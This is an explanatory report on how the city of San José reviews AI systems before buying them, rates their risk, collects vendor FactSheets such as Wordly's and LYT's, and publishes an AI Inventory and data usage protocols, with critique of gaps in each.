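# How San José reviews and discloses the AI systems it uses

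## How does San José decide whether a department may use an AI system?

San José, a Californian city of about 970,000 people, requires its departments to put an artificial intelligence (AI) system through an AI Review before they buy or deploy it. The Digital Privacy Office, a small unit in the city's Information Technology Department, checks the proposed system against the city's AI principles and privacy rules, under the direction of the City Digital Privacy Officer. Most of the systems do ordinary municipal work. Examples in the city's news release *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) include a tool that speeds up building permit reviews, software for planning bus routes and a network of licence plate readers.

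San José buys most of its AI systems, according to a self-assessment the city did before it had an AI policy. This makes review difficult because the people who trained a system usually work for the vendor, while the people who know what it is for work in the department that wants it. The Digital Privacy Office has to judge the system largely from what these two groups tell it.

### The rules behind the review

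The AI Review grew out of a privacy review. The mayor and city council adopted a Digital Privacy Policy in December 2020, and the city founded the Digital Privacy Office in October 2021 to carry it out. In 2023 the office added an "algorithmic review" for technologies that use AI or machine learning. The City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023) describes that procedure, which already included most of today's steps. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), dated 18 March 2024, is a separate manual for AI.

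The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect on 28 June 2024 as administrative policy 1.7.12. It makes the AI Review compulsory for anyone who buys, configures, develops, uses or maintains AI for the city, including contractors and volunteers. When the Finance Department invites bids, it must ask vendors to disclose AI. Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report the harm within 24 hours to their supervisor, the Digital Privacy Officer and the Office of Employee Relations.

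The policy also bans some uses outright:

- real-time and covert biometric identification;
- emotion analysis, such as software that classifies faces as happy or angry;
- fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety, with no meaningful human oversight;
- social scoring, which means tracking and classifying people by their behaviour, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics;
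- cognitive behavioural manipulation of people or vulnerable groups.

The list is open-ended, and its first item is ambiguous. The phrase "real-time and covert" may or may not cover a camera system that identifies people in real time but in plain view, with signs posted.

Khaled Tawfik, the chief information officer, approved the policy, and Jennifer Maguire, the city manager, approved it for posting. San Francisco instead set up its AI inventory by law, through an ordinance amending the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), which also created reporting requirements and enforcement measures. Undoing the ordinance would take another vote of elected members. San José enforces its administrative policy through management and contracts. An employee who ignores the AI Policy or the Handbook risks discipline up to dismissal, and a contractor risks a claim for breach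 of contract. City officers can revise the policy without going to the council, which is convenient when the technology changes every few months, but it also means they can remove the bans.

### Which systems need a review

Procurement staff, who are not AI specialists, need a way to spot AI in a proposal. The AI Handbook gives them three questions: whether the technology uses data to produce predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions; whether it supports or replaces human decision-making; and whether the vendor advertises it with words such as "personalized", "tailored" or "adaptive". One yes is enough to treat the product as a possible AI system. The questions are broad and deliberately crude, but a purchasing clerk can apply them by reading a brochure, without knowing how the software works.

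Many of the systems in the net do not need a full review. The city's examples of those that do are:

- predictive policing that affects where the city sends resources;
- matching one person or vehicle against many, as licence plate readers and facial recognition do;
- any AI purchase large enough to need a formal request for proposals;
- automation of a decision that a person would traditionally review;
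- AI that connects to city services, such as translation for the 311 information line.

Review is optional for video recommendations on the city's YouTube channel, for personalised notices of city events, and for software that follows strictly hard-coded rules, such as a program that calculates taxes owed.

The last example marks a change from the 2023 Manual, which put algorithms that levy fines or taxes, and those that regularly justify search warrants, on the compulsory list. The Handbook drops both entries. The lists are only illustrative, so the change may mean little in practice. But the exemption for rule-based software is hard to defend on grounds of harm, because a wrong tax bill does a resident the same harm whether the error comes from a programmer's rule or an AI model.

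### The seven steps

A department first sends the Digital Privacy Officer a request explaining what the system is for, what data it collects and what the city would gain by automating the task. A vendor's update to a product already in use can also start a review. Nobody can formally refuse a request at this point, though the purchasing office can pass one to the officer if it suspects that the product contains AI.

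Tying the review to purchasing leaves a gap, because free and very cheap tools may never reach a purchasing office. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study of city employees, describes three cities where IT staff reviewed AI outside the formal procurement checks, so they could cover such tools. San José's AI Policy formally covers them, since it applies to anyone who uses AI for the city. The Handbook also warns reviewers that outside consultants may be using AI on the city's behalf. In both cases, the office that reviews AI still relies on someone to report the use.

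The Digital Privacy Officer then rates the system as low, medium or high risk in a screening called the risk threshold analysis. Projects rated low risk don't need a full review, while medium- and high-risk systems go on to the assessment.

In the assessment the department fills in the Impact Assessment Form, and the vendor fills in the AI FactSheet, a description of the system's data, performance, bias and limits. The Form begins with the purpose of the project, including why the department wants to automate the task and what else it considered. It goes on to how residents will know that they are dealing with AI, how they can appeal an error, and whether the output could affect anyone's rights, finances or health. For human oversight the department picks one of four descriptions:

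- the system acts with no human intervention;
- people review its actions occasionally, after the fact;
- a person can override any individual action;
- the system only recommends, and cannot act without a person.

The remaining questions concern the vendor's role, access for people with disabilities, and liability, including who has the authority to switch the system off. The department that wants the system answers these questions, but neither it nor the vendor decides the outcome at this stage. The officer can ask the vendor for missing technical details.

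If the system poses a significant potential risk or is of particular public interest, the Digital Privacy Officer then engages the public through in-person sessions, aimed at communities that language barriers or poor internet access would keep from commenting online. Residents can influence the conditions of use but cannot veto the system. In the 2023 Manual, the office estimated that engaging residents properly takes two to three months and about 40 staff hours, which helps explain why only some projects get it.

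In the final review, the Digital Privacy Officer and the city's Cybersecurity Office approve the proposal, reject it or send it back for revision, consulting the City Attorney where needed. The chief information officer can refer a case to a council committee, and the riskiest proposals may need the full council's approval. Outright rejection seems to be unusual. The office wrote in the Manual that it "will rarely ever reject a project outright", because it could negotiate changes to most high-risk projects. But the city's undated *Digital Privacy Precedent*, a list of technologies that the officer has reviewed, records that the city has rejected some for conflicting with its privacy policy.

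The Manual also allowed approval only if a project's civic value clearly outweighed its privacy risk. The Handbook has no such rule. Reviewers check the system against the city's principles and privacy policies. Those principles include both effectiveness and equity, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

During pre-launch preparation, the office publishes the paperwork and adds the system to the AI Inventory, the city's public online list. Staff receive training, often from the vendor. Medium- and high-risk systems may also need a Data Usage Protocol, the city's written rules on what a particular system may collect, who may use the data and what the department must report each year. The Manual describes a typical protocol as three to five pages long, covering authorised and prohibited uses, retention, sharing, security and training. The Handbook lists the protocol under pre-launch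 preparation, but the office has to draft it well before then because it incorporates residents' comments. The Handbook includes no further opportunity to refuse the system at this stage.

Monitoring is the last step. If there is a Data Usage Protocol, the department writes a one- or two-page report each year on performance and future plans. The AI Policy also requires the city to halt a system if staff or the Digital Privacy Officer determine that it no longer produces a positive outcome. The chief information officer can grant an exception or approve a gradual phase-out instead.

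### How the office rates risk

A system's risk rating determines how much scrutiny it gets. The risk threshold analysis combines the affected person's inability to opt out with the severity of the potential harm. Severity has five components: the type of output, the level of human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The city ranks the possibilities within each component. It treats a decision as riskier than a forecast, no oversight as riskier than requiring a person to act each time, and an effect on civil rights as riskier than an effect on recreation. The city added duration and reversibility in 2024.

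The three levels look roughly like this in the AI Handbook:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out | People opt in | People are in unless they opt out | No way out |
| Output | Predictions, for information only | Suggestions; a person decides | Decisions with little or no human input |
| Data | Anonymised | Identifiable | Highly sensitive, such as Social Security numbers |
| Effects | Short-term and reversible | Temporary effects on quality of life | Profound effects on work, health, liberty or safety |
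| Example | Matching people to appointment slots | Evaluating loan applications for a loan officer | Identifying faces in real time |

When the level is unclear, the officer should choose the higher one. The Handbook gives no formula for combining the components, and its examples suggest that their weight varies from case to case. It rates software that evaluates loan applications as medium risk because a loan officer makes the final decision, but it rates software that recommends criminal sentences as high risk, even though that software also only makes recommendations. That result is sensible, but an officer could not derive it from the scales alone. Some of the high-risk examples are also out of date. The AI Policy now bans fully automated decisions, so an unsupervised system that decides who gets insurance or a job could hardly pass review.

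One example in the Handbook is deliberately hard to classify. It is a chatbot built on ChatGPT that gives residents information about applying for social welfare programmes. The city says the risk could be medium or high depending on the context, and leaves the decision to the Digital Privacy Officer's expertise.

Residents can easily opt out of the chatbot if they can phone or visit an office instead, but opting out is much harder if the phone line closes at five or the chatbot is the only service in their language. The chatbot's output can have the same effect as a refusal, even though it only gives information, because a resident who reads that she probably does not qualify may never apply. No employee will check each reply before the resident sees it. If staff read a sample of conversations every week, they would provide the periodic oversight typical of medium risk, while a chatbot that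 nobody monitors fits the high-risk description.

The area of impact is also hard to classify. The Handbook counts automated distribution of social benefits among the significant impacts of a high-risk system. This chatbot doesn't distribute benefits, so the officer must decide whether explaining a benefit is close enough to awarding one. If the chatbot gives a wrong deadline, a family might lose a month of support, and the Handbook expressly leaves open whether a month is short-term or mid-term. The family can apply again, so the harm is partly reversible if somebody notices the mistake and the programme pays arrears.

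Medium is a fair rating if the chatbot has a staffed alternative, is checked regularly and links to the official rules. Without these safeguards it belongs in the high category, and the rule for unclear cases also supports that rating. Both levels lead to a full review, so the choice between them mainly affects whether the city consults residents, writes a Data Usage Protocol or involves the council. The choice between low and medium matters more, because a low-rated system can go ahead without an Impact Assessment Form or a FactSheet.

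### Problems with the rating

The descriptions of the risk levels combine how dangerous a system is with how much the city knows about it. A low-risk system's accuracy figures "are known". A medium-risk system's are "mostly known", and the city may not know how the vendor stores sensitive data. High-risk systems come with no documentation of how they handle personal data. These criteria give a harmless scheduling tool a higher risk level if its vendor discloses little, and they make a tool for deciding who gets housing look safer than it is if it is thoroughly documented.

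Counting missing information as risk is cautious, and it rewards vendors who document their products. But a single label does not show whether the city needs better documentation or needs to restrict or refuse a dangerous system. The order of the steps makes this worse, because the officer rates the system in step two and the FactSheet, which should contain the accuracy figures, does not arrive until step three.

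Some examples do not fit the definitions of their risk levels. Low-risk systems are supposed to use anonymised information, but the low-risk examples include software that compiles a comprehensive profile of a client.

One official, the Digital Privacy Officer, drafts AI policy, rates the risk, coordinates the assessment, runs the public sessions and shares the final decision. The Cybersecurity Office provides a second review at the end, but the Handbook does not require a second opinion on a low rating or a written reason for it. *An AI Risk Assessment Framework for the Procurement Process*, from a Paragon Fellowship project for the city, proposed a matrix of more than 60 questions that awards points for the answers and converts the total into a low, medium or high rating. Two reviewers using it should agree more often, and outsiders could check the arithmetic. Somebody would still have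 to use judgement to set the points, but the same points would apply to every system.

The AI Handbook defends the analysis as a practical tool for a city with limited resources, and San José does have few privacy staff. Slides that the GovAI Coalition (2024), a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023, used at a June meeting show one privacy officer, one analyst and one fellow. In August 2025 the City of San José advertised a temporary analyst post with funding expected to last until June 2026. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) recommended the city's risk-tiered review to state governments and considered the office's lack of a dedicated budget line an advantage of the model.

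An office of this size cannot ask 60 questions about every piece of software, so a quick screening is reasonable. But limited capacity does not explain the lack of written reasons. Writing a sentence on each of the five components would take a few minutes and would let a successor, an auditor or a resident see why a system wasn't reviewed.

### A later Handbook?

The March 2024 edition appears to be the city's latest. The Digital Government Hub's entry for a *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025) refers to the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template with blanks for the adopting agency's name, not a newer city edition. The template shows how the shared model has developed since San José wrote its own version.

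The template keeps the seven steps and the reviewer's discretion. It adds questions about privacy, misuse and public objections, and it covers effects on protected classes, where San José's form covers only effects on children. Under the template, vendors should submit a new FactSheet after any material change, and an unclear risk level should lead to a full review. The template is less strict about regular usage reports, which a Data Usage Protocol "may require" but San José's Handbook makes mandatory. The template does not bind San José unless the city adopts it.

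### Staff use of chatbots

Employees can draft a memo with ChatGPT without going through the seven steps each time. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025, version of 24 April) cover this kind of use. Unless they have a city-issued tool, staff may enter only information suitable for public release. They must check the chatbot's output, use an account reserved for city work, and report each new type of use once through a short form.

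Here employees rate the risk themselves, based on what would happen if the information leaked and what harm the output could do. Drafting an internal email is low risk, and drafting a public document is mid-risk. High-risk uses, such as evaluating job applicants or imitating a person's voice, are prohibited unless the Information Technology Department approves an exception, which a department requests by filing an AI Review form. Self-rating is probably the only workable method for a task that takes five minutes. It relies on training, which the city planned to extend to more than 1,000 employees, about 15% of its workforce, in 2026, according to the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José Announces Graduation of AI Upskilling Program Cohort* (2025).

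The decision also relies on clear risk labels, but the April 2025 revision left some of them inconsistent. The city renamed the risk levels to match the Handbook but did not update all the text, so the section on mid-risk uses still describes press material and job postings as high-risk. Programming is high-risk in the change log and mid-risk in the appendix, and only one of those categories requires permission.

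## What do vendors disclose, and is it enough to judge a system?

The Digital Privacy Office's main source of technical evidence about a system is the vendor's AI FactSheet, which the city compares to a nutrition label.

### Where the form came from

In 2019, IBM researchers proposed factsheets for AI, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. San José adapted IBM's format for its own purchases in its *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, which is undated but has a file timestamp of January 2023.

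The city attached a completed example about an IBM program that writes captions for images. According to the example, people rated the captions 3.7 out of 5 on average, a test found a clear bias towards male-specific words, and nobody had tested the program on ordinary phone photos.

Vendors hesitated to answer when San José's staff asked about privacy and data use, according to the GovAI Coalition's account of its founding. Staff in other governments had the same problem, so San José called a meeting of about 50 agencies in the first week of November 2023. The group went public as the GovAI Coalition in March 2024 with a shared FactSheet, policy templates and contract terms. A questionnaire that many customers use is harder for a vendor to ignore than one from a single city.

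By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. The council voted that month to make it an independent nonprofit, which the city expected to take about nine months. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the change, and later income is to include private-sector sponsorships, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. Companies that fill in the FactSheet could therefore help fund the body that maintains it.

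Vendors have joined in more slowly than governments. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) set a target of 100 completed FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In slides from August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported 850 member agencies but only "50+" FactSheets.

### What vendors have to answer

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, with a file timestamp of January 2025, is a later version of the shared template. After stating what the system is for, the vendor describes:

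- the training data, and whether the vendor obtained and licensed all of it legally;
- the test data and the conditions of testing;
- the type of model, how often it changes and whether customers can keep the old version;
- the performance metrics and the system's current results on them;
- any biases, and how the system handles them;
- the conditions in which the system works well or badly, and the errors it can make;
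- how the system explains its output;
- the data protection standards it meets.

A second part covers monitoring, human correction of the output, and access for people with disabilities. Here the vendor also states whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy and whether the agency can read the study.

The template covers more ground than San José's 2023 form, but some of its questions are easier to evade. In 2023 the city asked vendors for figures such as false positive and false negative rates, and asked whether they had measured performance on the same data they used for training. The template omits this second question, which matters because a model can do very well on examples it has already seen. The city also asked whether vendors had tested for bias by race and gender, how they had done it and what they had found. The template's main bias question is about which biases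 the tool "exhibits", and a company that has never tested for bias can truthfully reply that it knows of none.

Vendors do not have to provide a FactSheet for every sale. San José's AI Policy of June 2024 requires them to provide technical documentation "at the request of" the Digital Privacy Officer, and the FactSheet is one example of what they might provide. The AI Handbook requires the form only in a full review. These terms may have changed, because city officials approved an updated policy framework for AI and data in April 2026, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*.

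Companies bidding for a large contract can face harder questions. San José's Handbook suggests that bidders explain how accuracy varies with the data and whether the training data represent the communities the system covers. The FactSheet has no direct equivalent of either question. Bidders also answer some questions in plain language, and a subject expert must make sure the answers are meaningful. The Handbook suggests scoring each category from zero to five, but the city can choose another method for a particular bid.

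### Wordly's answers

Wordly sells the live translation software that San José uses at council meetings. Wordly's *AI FactSheet* is undated, but the file's timestamp is 21 May 2024. The company answered nearly every question, some with figures.

The software turns speech into text and then translates the text, so errors can enter at either stage. Wordly measures the first stage by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. It reports a rate "generally under 10%" for most of its more than 50 languages and under 5% for the five most commonly used.

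A resident who speaks for two minutes says roughly 300 words, so an error rate of 5% would mean about 15 mistakes and a rate of 10% about 30. Some would be harmless, but word error rate counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" equally. Wordly gives no figure for the remaining languages, which could be almost half of the list. It also doesn't name the five most used languages, so a reviewer can't tell whether they include Vietnamese, which many San José residents speak.

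For a Vietnamese speaker following a meeting held in English, translation quality matters at least as much. Wordly measures it by BLEU, a score based on how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The company gives no scores, only the rating "good" for every language and "excellent" for the top five. It explains that BLEU scores do not compare well across languages, which is true, but the city could still use a Vietnamese score to compare Wordly with a competitor if both had translated the same test sentences.

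Wordly describes its test data as proprietary, legally collected and not obtained from customers. It does not describe the recordings, which could be of studio speech or of people interrupting each other in a crowded room. Council meetings are full of street names, acronyms and different accents, so results from studio speech would be a poor guide to the system's accuracy there. The company warns that noise and loud music cause problems but gives no error rate for those conditions.

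The figures may also be out of date. Wordly tests its models at least quarterly and replaces them when others do better, usually without the customer having to do anything. This should improve the service, but results from 2024 may describe models that the city no longer uses.

Wordly's two statements on bias are hard to reconcile. It first reports no known bias except a preference for masculine pronouns when the software translates from an ungendered language into a gendered one. Asked later about bias studies, it writes that bias affecting accuracy or reliability is in general "not present in the type of models used by Wordly". But a preference for masculine pronouns can make a translation inaccurate. Tagalog, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so when a resident talks about her female doctor in Tagalog, the English translation the council reads might call the doctor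 "he".

The second statement doesn't answer the question either, because Wordly neither offers a study nor says that none exists. A reviewer could not tell whether anyone had compared error rates across accents, dialects or age groups. To manage bias, the company relies on customers to report it by email or phone, but a resident who needs the translation may not understand the original well enough to notice a mistake.

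Other parts of the FactSheet are useful. Staff can respond to the warning about noise by improving the microphones, and they can add local names and acronyms to a glossary that the software will follow. But they would need to run their own test to find out how well the software handles a council meeting. They could run recordings of past meetings through it and have bilingual staff mark the errors that change the meaning. The Impact Assessment Form already includes a question about how the city can test a system before using it.

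### What other vendors disclose

Most vendors disclose less about performance than Wordly does. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had sent to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. The four researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the firm TechBetter, also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

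Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a transparency rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. An answer with little or no relevant information gets one point, a partial answer gets two, and a specific, substantive answer gets three.

Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 earned three points. On training data, 22 got only one point. One of them wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without specifying the underlying data. Ten more got two points, usually for naming the type of data without explaining how they obtained it or whom it represented. For example, the maker of a tool that reviews building permits trained it on past project files from municipalities. A city with unusual building rules would want to know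 which municipalities.

The answers on performance were no better. No vendor earned three points, and 21 of the 39 gave no results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. Vendors that gave figures had typically tested on internal or proprietary data. None of them had used a public test set, whereas IBM did in San José's 2023 example. One chatbot company reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% but did not explain its method, so it received two points.

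Several vendors gave business results instead, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. Buyers may well want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

Under this rubric, Wordly would probably get two points for performance and one for training data. Its FactSheet is therefore a reasonable example of the problem, though it is better than most on performance.

### Why vendors hold back

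Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about public records law, because a competitor could request anything they wrote to a government. They also wanted to protect trade secrets, such as the prompts and fine-tuning methods they use to adapt a general model to a particular task. Other vendors could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Wordly is in a similar position, since it uses models that other companies trained on data they had collected themselves.

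Trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding results. A company can publish its error rate for Vietnamese without revealing how its software works. But *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a translation software vendor that called its accuracy figure proprietary, even though the agency had to compare the vendor's bid with others. A vendor that relies on another company's model has a better excuse for leaving out details about training data, but it can still test the finished product.

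San José publishes the FactSheets of approved systems in the AI Inventory, which may make vendors more cautious. Residents can see what a company has claimed, but the company has a reason to claim less. The coalition's collection also includes FactSheets with restricted access. Comparing these with the public ones could show whether vendors disclose more when access is restricted.

### Using the form to start a conversation

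Kuehnert and colleagues found that people from both vendors and agencies still valued the FactSheet as a way to begin a working relationship. One city's privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers but made an honest effort, because it knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

An agency can also use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and an agency could ask what those reviews involve.

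The researchers therefore advise local governments not to rely on FactSheets for rigorous technical evaluation, and to combine them with independent audits, small pilots and system testing. They also advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone.

This is sensible advice, but the study did not test whether these additions lead to better purchases, and the researchers call their argument for the additions a hypothesis. The evidence that the form improves dialogue comes from interviews, not from a comparison of what agencies knew before and after they talked to a vendor. These conversations also do little for residents unless staff write down what they learn, because the public otherwise sees only the vendor's vague original answers.

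Audits and pilots take staff time, and San José's privacy office has little to spare. Sharing results would help, because one city's test of Wordly would be useful to every other city thinking of buying it. The coalition designed its registry partly so that agencies could post their experiences with vendors alongside the FactSheets.

The study is limited as evidence about San José because it covers FactSheets that vendors sent to the coalition, not the city's own decisions. Many vendors treated the form as a way to attract customers, and they might disclose more if the Digital Privacy Officer pressed them during a sale. But companies that volunteer for a transparency scheme are probably more open than those that stay away, so vendors in general may disclose even less.

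The scores also involve judgement. The Center for Democracy & Technology did not design its rubric for a form with many separate questions, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards each score.

The researchers were also close to their subject, having volunteered in the coalition, attended its meetings and discussed interim findings with its members. In TechBetter's post *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan describes the paper as a collaboration with the coalition. This closeness may have made the researchers more sympathetic to the form, but they still reported poor results.

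### Putting the answers in the contract

Polsky and Doty argued in March 2024 that voluntary commitments were important but insufficient. They wanted agencies to attach the coalition's standard clauses to their contracts. These clauses require a vendor to keep an accurate FactSheet, explain how its system produces outputs and show that it manages bias effectively. Doty was then a privacy and AI analyst for San José, and the article discloses that one of its authors worked for the city.

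Their argument depends on buying power. AI companies do not want to build one product for California and another for Texas, and state and local agencies together are a significant group of customers. If enough agencies insist on the same form and clauses, complying will cost a company less than losing the sales. The company can also save time by giving the same FactSheet to many customers.

The article was published in the same month the coalition released its templates, so its claims about their effect are predictions. The small number of FactSheets and their low scores suggest that the form alone has not put much pressure on vendors. These results do not show whether the contract clauses work, because the 2026 study covered voluntary disclosure.

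A contract clause would help most when a vendor has information but doesn't want to share it. For example, San José could require Wordly to report error rates for each language and to notify the city whenever it changes a model. But Wordly could not describe training data it has never seen, even if a clause required it. Someone at the city would also have to check Wordly's answers, or the clause would matter only in a dispute after something had gone wrong.

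The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, cautions that even the strictest contract is not a failsafe. Unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can also drag out negotiations or make them fail. San José's AI Policy lets the city adjust its demands to each purchase, because the Finance Department must ask vendors to comply with the city's Requirements for AI Systems only when the Digital Privacy Officer requests it.

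## What can the public see in the AI Inventory, and what is missing?

A vendor's FactSheet should become public once the city approves the system and adds it to the AI Inventory. The Digital Privacy Office has kept this list since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of civic technology projects. The office first called it the Algorithm Register, and the page's address still contained that name in March 2024, when the American Planning Association published *AI Governance for San Jose* (2024), a listing of the city's guidance for planners.

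KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (June 2026) reports that San José and San Francisco released their "first" inventories "in recent months". San José's AI Handbook already linked to an online inventory in March 2024, so the report is wrong about San José unless the reporter meant a new kind of list.

### What belongs on the list

In the Handbook, the City of San José commits to publishing the Impact Assessment Form with each FactSheet, updating the list regularly and archiving systems as it retires them. The Handbook doesn't specify whether the public can read the archive, which would matter to a resident disputing something a retired system did.

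The city's documents also leave it unclear which systems the list should cover. One passage in the Handbook describes it as a list of the AI systems the city currently uses, while another limits it to systems that have been approved. The city's earlier self-assessment described a register of only those approved systems "that impact the public", which could leave out a program that summarises contracts for the city's own lawyers. Under the broadest reading, the list could include autocorrect, which the Handbook gives as an example of low-risk AI, even though nobody needs a public entry for it.

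Low-risk systems are the main omission that the rules allow. They need no Impact Assessment Form or FactSheet, and the Handbook does not clearly require even a one-line entry for them. A resident who can't find a system on the list therefore can't tell whether the office rated it low risk, has not reviewed it yet or doesn't know about it. Listing each low-risk system's name, department and rating would take little work and would show residents which systems the office has rated low risk.

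Older systems may also be missing, because software that the city bought before 2023 and has not changed since might never have triggered a review. Rejected systems don't belong in the inventory, since it covers only what the city uses.

The rules give the city much less leeway with a medium- or high-risk system that it has approved and put into service, which should be on the list with both documents. Proactive disclosure of AI use is also a principle of San José's AI Policy, so a narrow reading of the Handbook would be hard to reconcile with the policy the Handbook is supposed to carry out.

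### What a resident can learn about bus signal priority

The city has published its review, the vendor's FactSheet and the department's Impact Assessment Form for bus signal priority, which gives buses green lights as they approach an intersection. The review and FactSheet are undated, but their file has a timestamp of 31 January 2023.

The documents explain the system well. Software from the company LYT uses a bus's position, speed, route and punctuality to predict how many seconds it will take to reach the coming intersections. LYT then sends a request over the internet to the city's signal controller. Older systems needed an antenna on the signal pole and sent the request when a bus entered a fixed zone. In the City of San José's FactSheet, LYT says it retrains the model every week on past trips along the same routes and tests it on later trips, as good practice requires.

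LYT measures accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual arrival times, but doesn't give the figure. An error of 30 seconds could hold a light green for an empty bus lane, though three seconds would hardly matter. The company also removes outlier trips from its training data, so the predictions may be worse when a bus runs unusually late.

The department's answers are more candid. The City of San José's Impact Assessment Form describes how staff rode the buses and compared LYT's predictions with actual arrivals, but it gives no results. Asked how anyone would notice an error, the department replied that operators and residents would not know directly, but could see buses waiting a long time or a signal flashing. An auditor can get a login to LYT's portal, which shows bus locations and signal requests in real time. If the system fails, staff can turn it off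 and the lights will work as they did before.

The form also discloses that drivers on side streets will wait longer if the system is inaccurate. But the reviewer told staff to judge the project by comparing bus travel times before and after installation, which would not measure those delays. The public can learn from the documents that the system might slow these drivers down, but not by how much.

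The documents also show that the city reviewed and approved the system after its buses had started using it. When the department filled in the form, it had already installed the system at 121 of the 122 intersections on routes 66 and 68. This doesn't show that anyone broke the AI Policy, which requires a review before deployment, because the policy came more than a year later.

The review also contains a small mistake. It puts a "Department of Technology" in charge of the project, while the form names the Department of Transportation, which is where a resident would take a complaint about a traffic light.

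The bigger problem is that the review is out of date. It covers two routes, but the City of San José reported that all routes were using the system by 31 October 2025, as part of an upgrade at 671 traffic signals. That is more than five times the number in the form. The reviewer had suggested exploring other routes if the benefits continued, so the expansion follows that advice. A new review would still be useful, because delays that are tolerable along two routes could add up where many routes cross. The Handbook recommends regular reviews but does not list a wider rollout of the same software among the events that trigger one.

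The benefits seem to have lasted. *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, 2026) reports a 20% increase in bus speeds. Smart Cities Dive puts the number of bus routes involved at 24 and adds that the pilot had halved the time buses spent at red lights. At a 20% higher speed, a 30-minute trip takes 25 minutes, or about 17% less time, which is close to the 2023 review's estimate, based on a 2019 pilot, that the system could cut travel times by more than 15%.

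### Checking the list against the city's announcements

Residents can check the inventory against the city's own publicity. In its October 2025 news release, the City of San José named a building permit tool, bus route optimisation, object detection and licence plate readers.

Bus route optimisation is probably another name for the signal priority system, since the Department of Transportation runs both and the buses belong to the regional transit agency, VTA. Licence plate readers need a full review, so they should be in the inventory too.

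The permit tool is harder to classify. Axios' *What SF can learn from San Jose's AI deployment* (September 2025) described it as a pilot that checks applications before staff review them. The Handbook does not explain whether a pilot counts as a deployed system. A pilot ought to count, at least when it handles real applications, because an applicant who receives a wrong correction loses the same time either way. The same question applies to object detection, which the city has been testing on public streets.

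The assistants that employees build for themselves fit the inventory least well. To earn a certificate in the city's staff AI course, participants had to present a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to course slides (City of San José, 2025). In the October news release, the city then invited bids for a platform on which its 7,000 employees could create their own assistants, some without writing code. The city wanted the platform to connect to its internal systems and data.

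A purchase of this kind needs an AI Review, so the platform should get an entry once the city approves and deploys it. But that one entry could cover hundreds of assistants with very different uses. An assistant that helps staff decide which complaints to investigate first probably needs its own public record, unlike one that reformats meeting notes. Residents would not learn about the complaints assistant from a FactSheet on the underlying platform. The Handbook asks for equivalent information when the city develops an AI system itself, which could cover such an assistant, but it doesn't explain when instructions typed into a chatbot become a system.

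### Protocols, annual reports and comments

Residents may care less about the model behind a street camera or microphone than about who keeps the recordings. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, a companion page to the AI Inventory, covers such questions. In July 2026 it included protocols for two systems that show how much the city's rules can vary in detail.

The first protocol covers cameras on city vehicles that look for potholes, graffiti, abandoned vehicles and blocked lanes. Within a month, the city must delete the data or de-identify it, which includes blurring faces, addresses and licence plates. It may not use the data to identify a person or investigate anyone's immigration status. Police do not monitor the footage, but they can ask for stored recordings. The vehicles carry a decal stating that a city vehicle is present, which does little to warn people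 about the camera, but the city also promises to notify residents along the route.

The protocol, last updated in April 2024, requires the city to publish what the software detected well or poorly after the pilot ends "in 2024". The pilot continued past that year, and the city held meetings about a second phase in February 2025 and released a status update on 1 April 2025. In July 2026, the page still linked to that update, and the protocol still gave 2024 as the end date. The city had translated the meeting slides into Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese, but it linked to recordings only in English, Spanish and Chinese, not Vietnamese.

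The protocol for gunshot detection, updated in February 2023, has stricter reporting rules. The system records about three seconds of audio when it detects a sound like a gunshot, then alerts the police. By 1 March each year, the Police Department must send the Digital Privacy Officer a report on the previous calendar year. The officer must remove confidential information and publish the report within 90 days, or post a notice if it will take longer. If the system was operating in 2025, residents should have been able to read that year's report, or at least a notice of delay, by 30 May 2026.

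The department has to count false alarms, correct alerts and missed gunshots by location. Many FactSheets lack results like these. A neighbourhood group could use them to see whether false alarms keep sending police to the same streets. But a gunshot counts as missed only if somebody reported it to 911. If people in one area call less often, the system will look more accurate there than it is.

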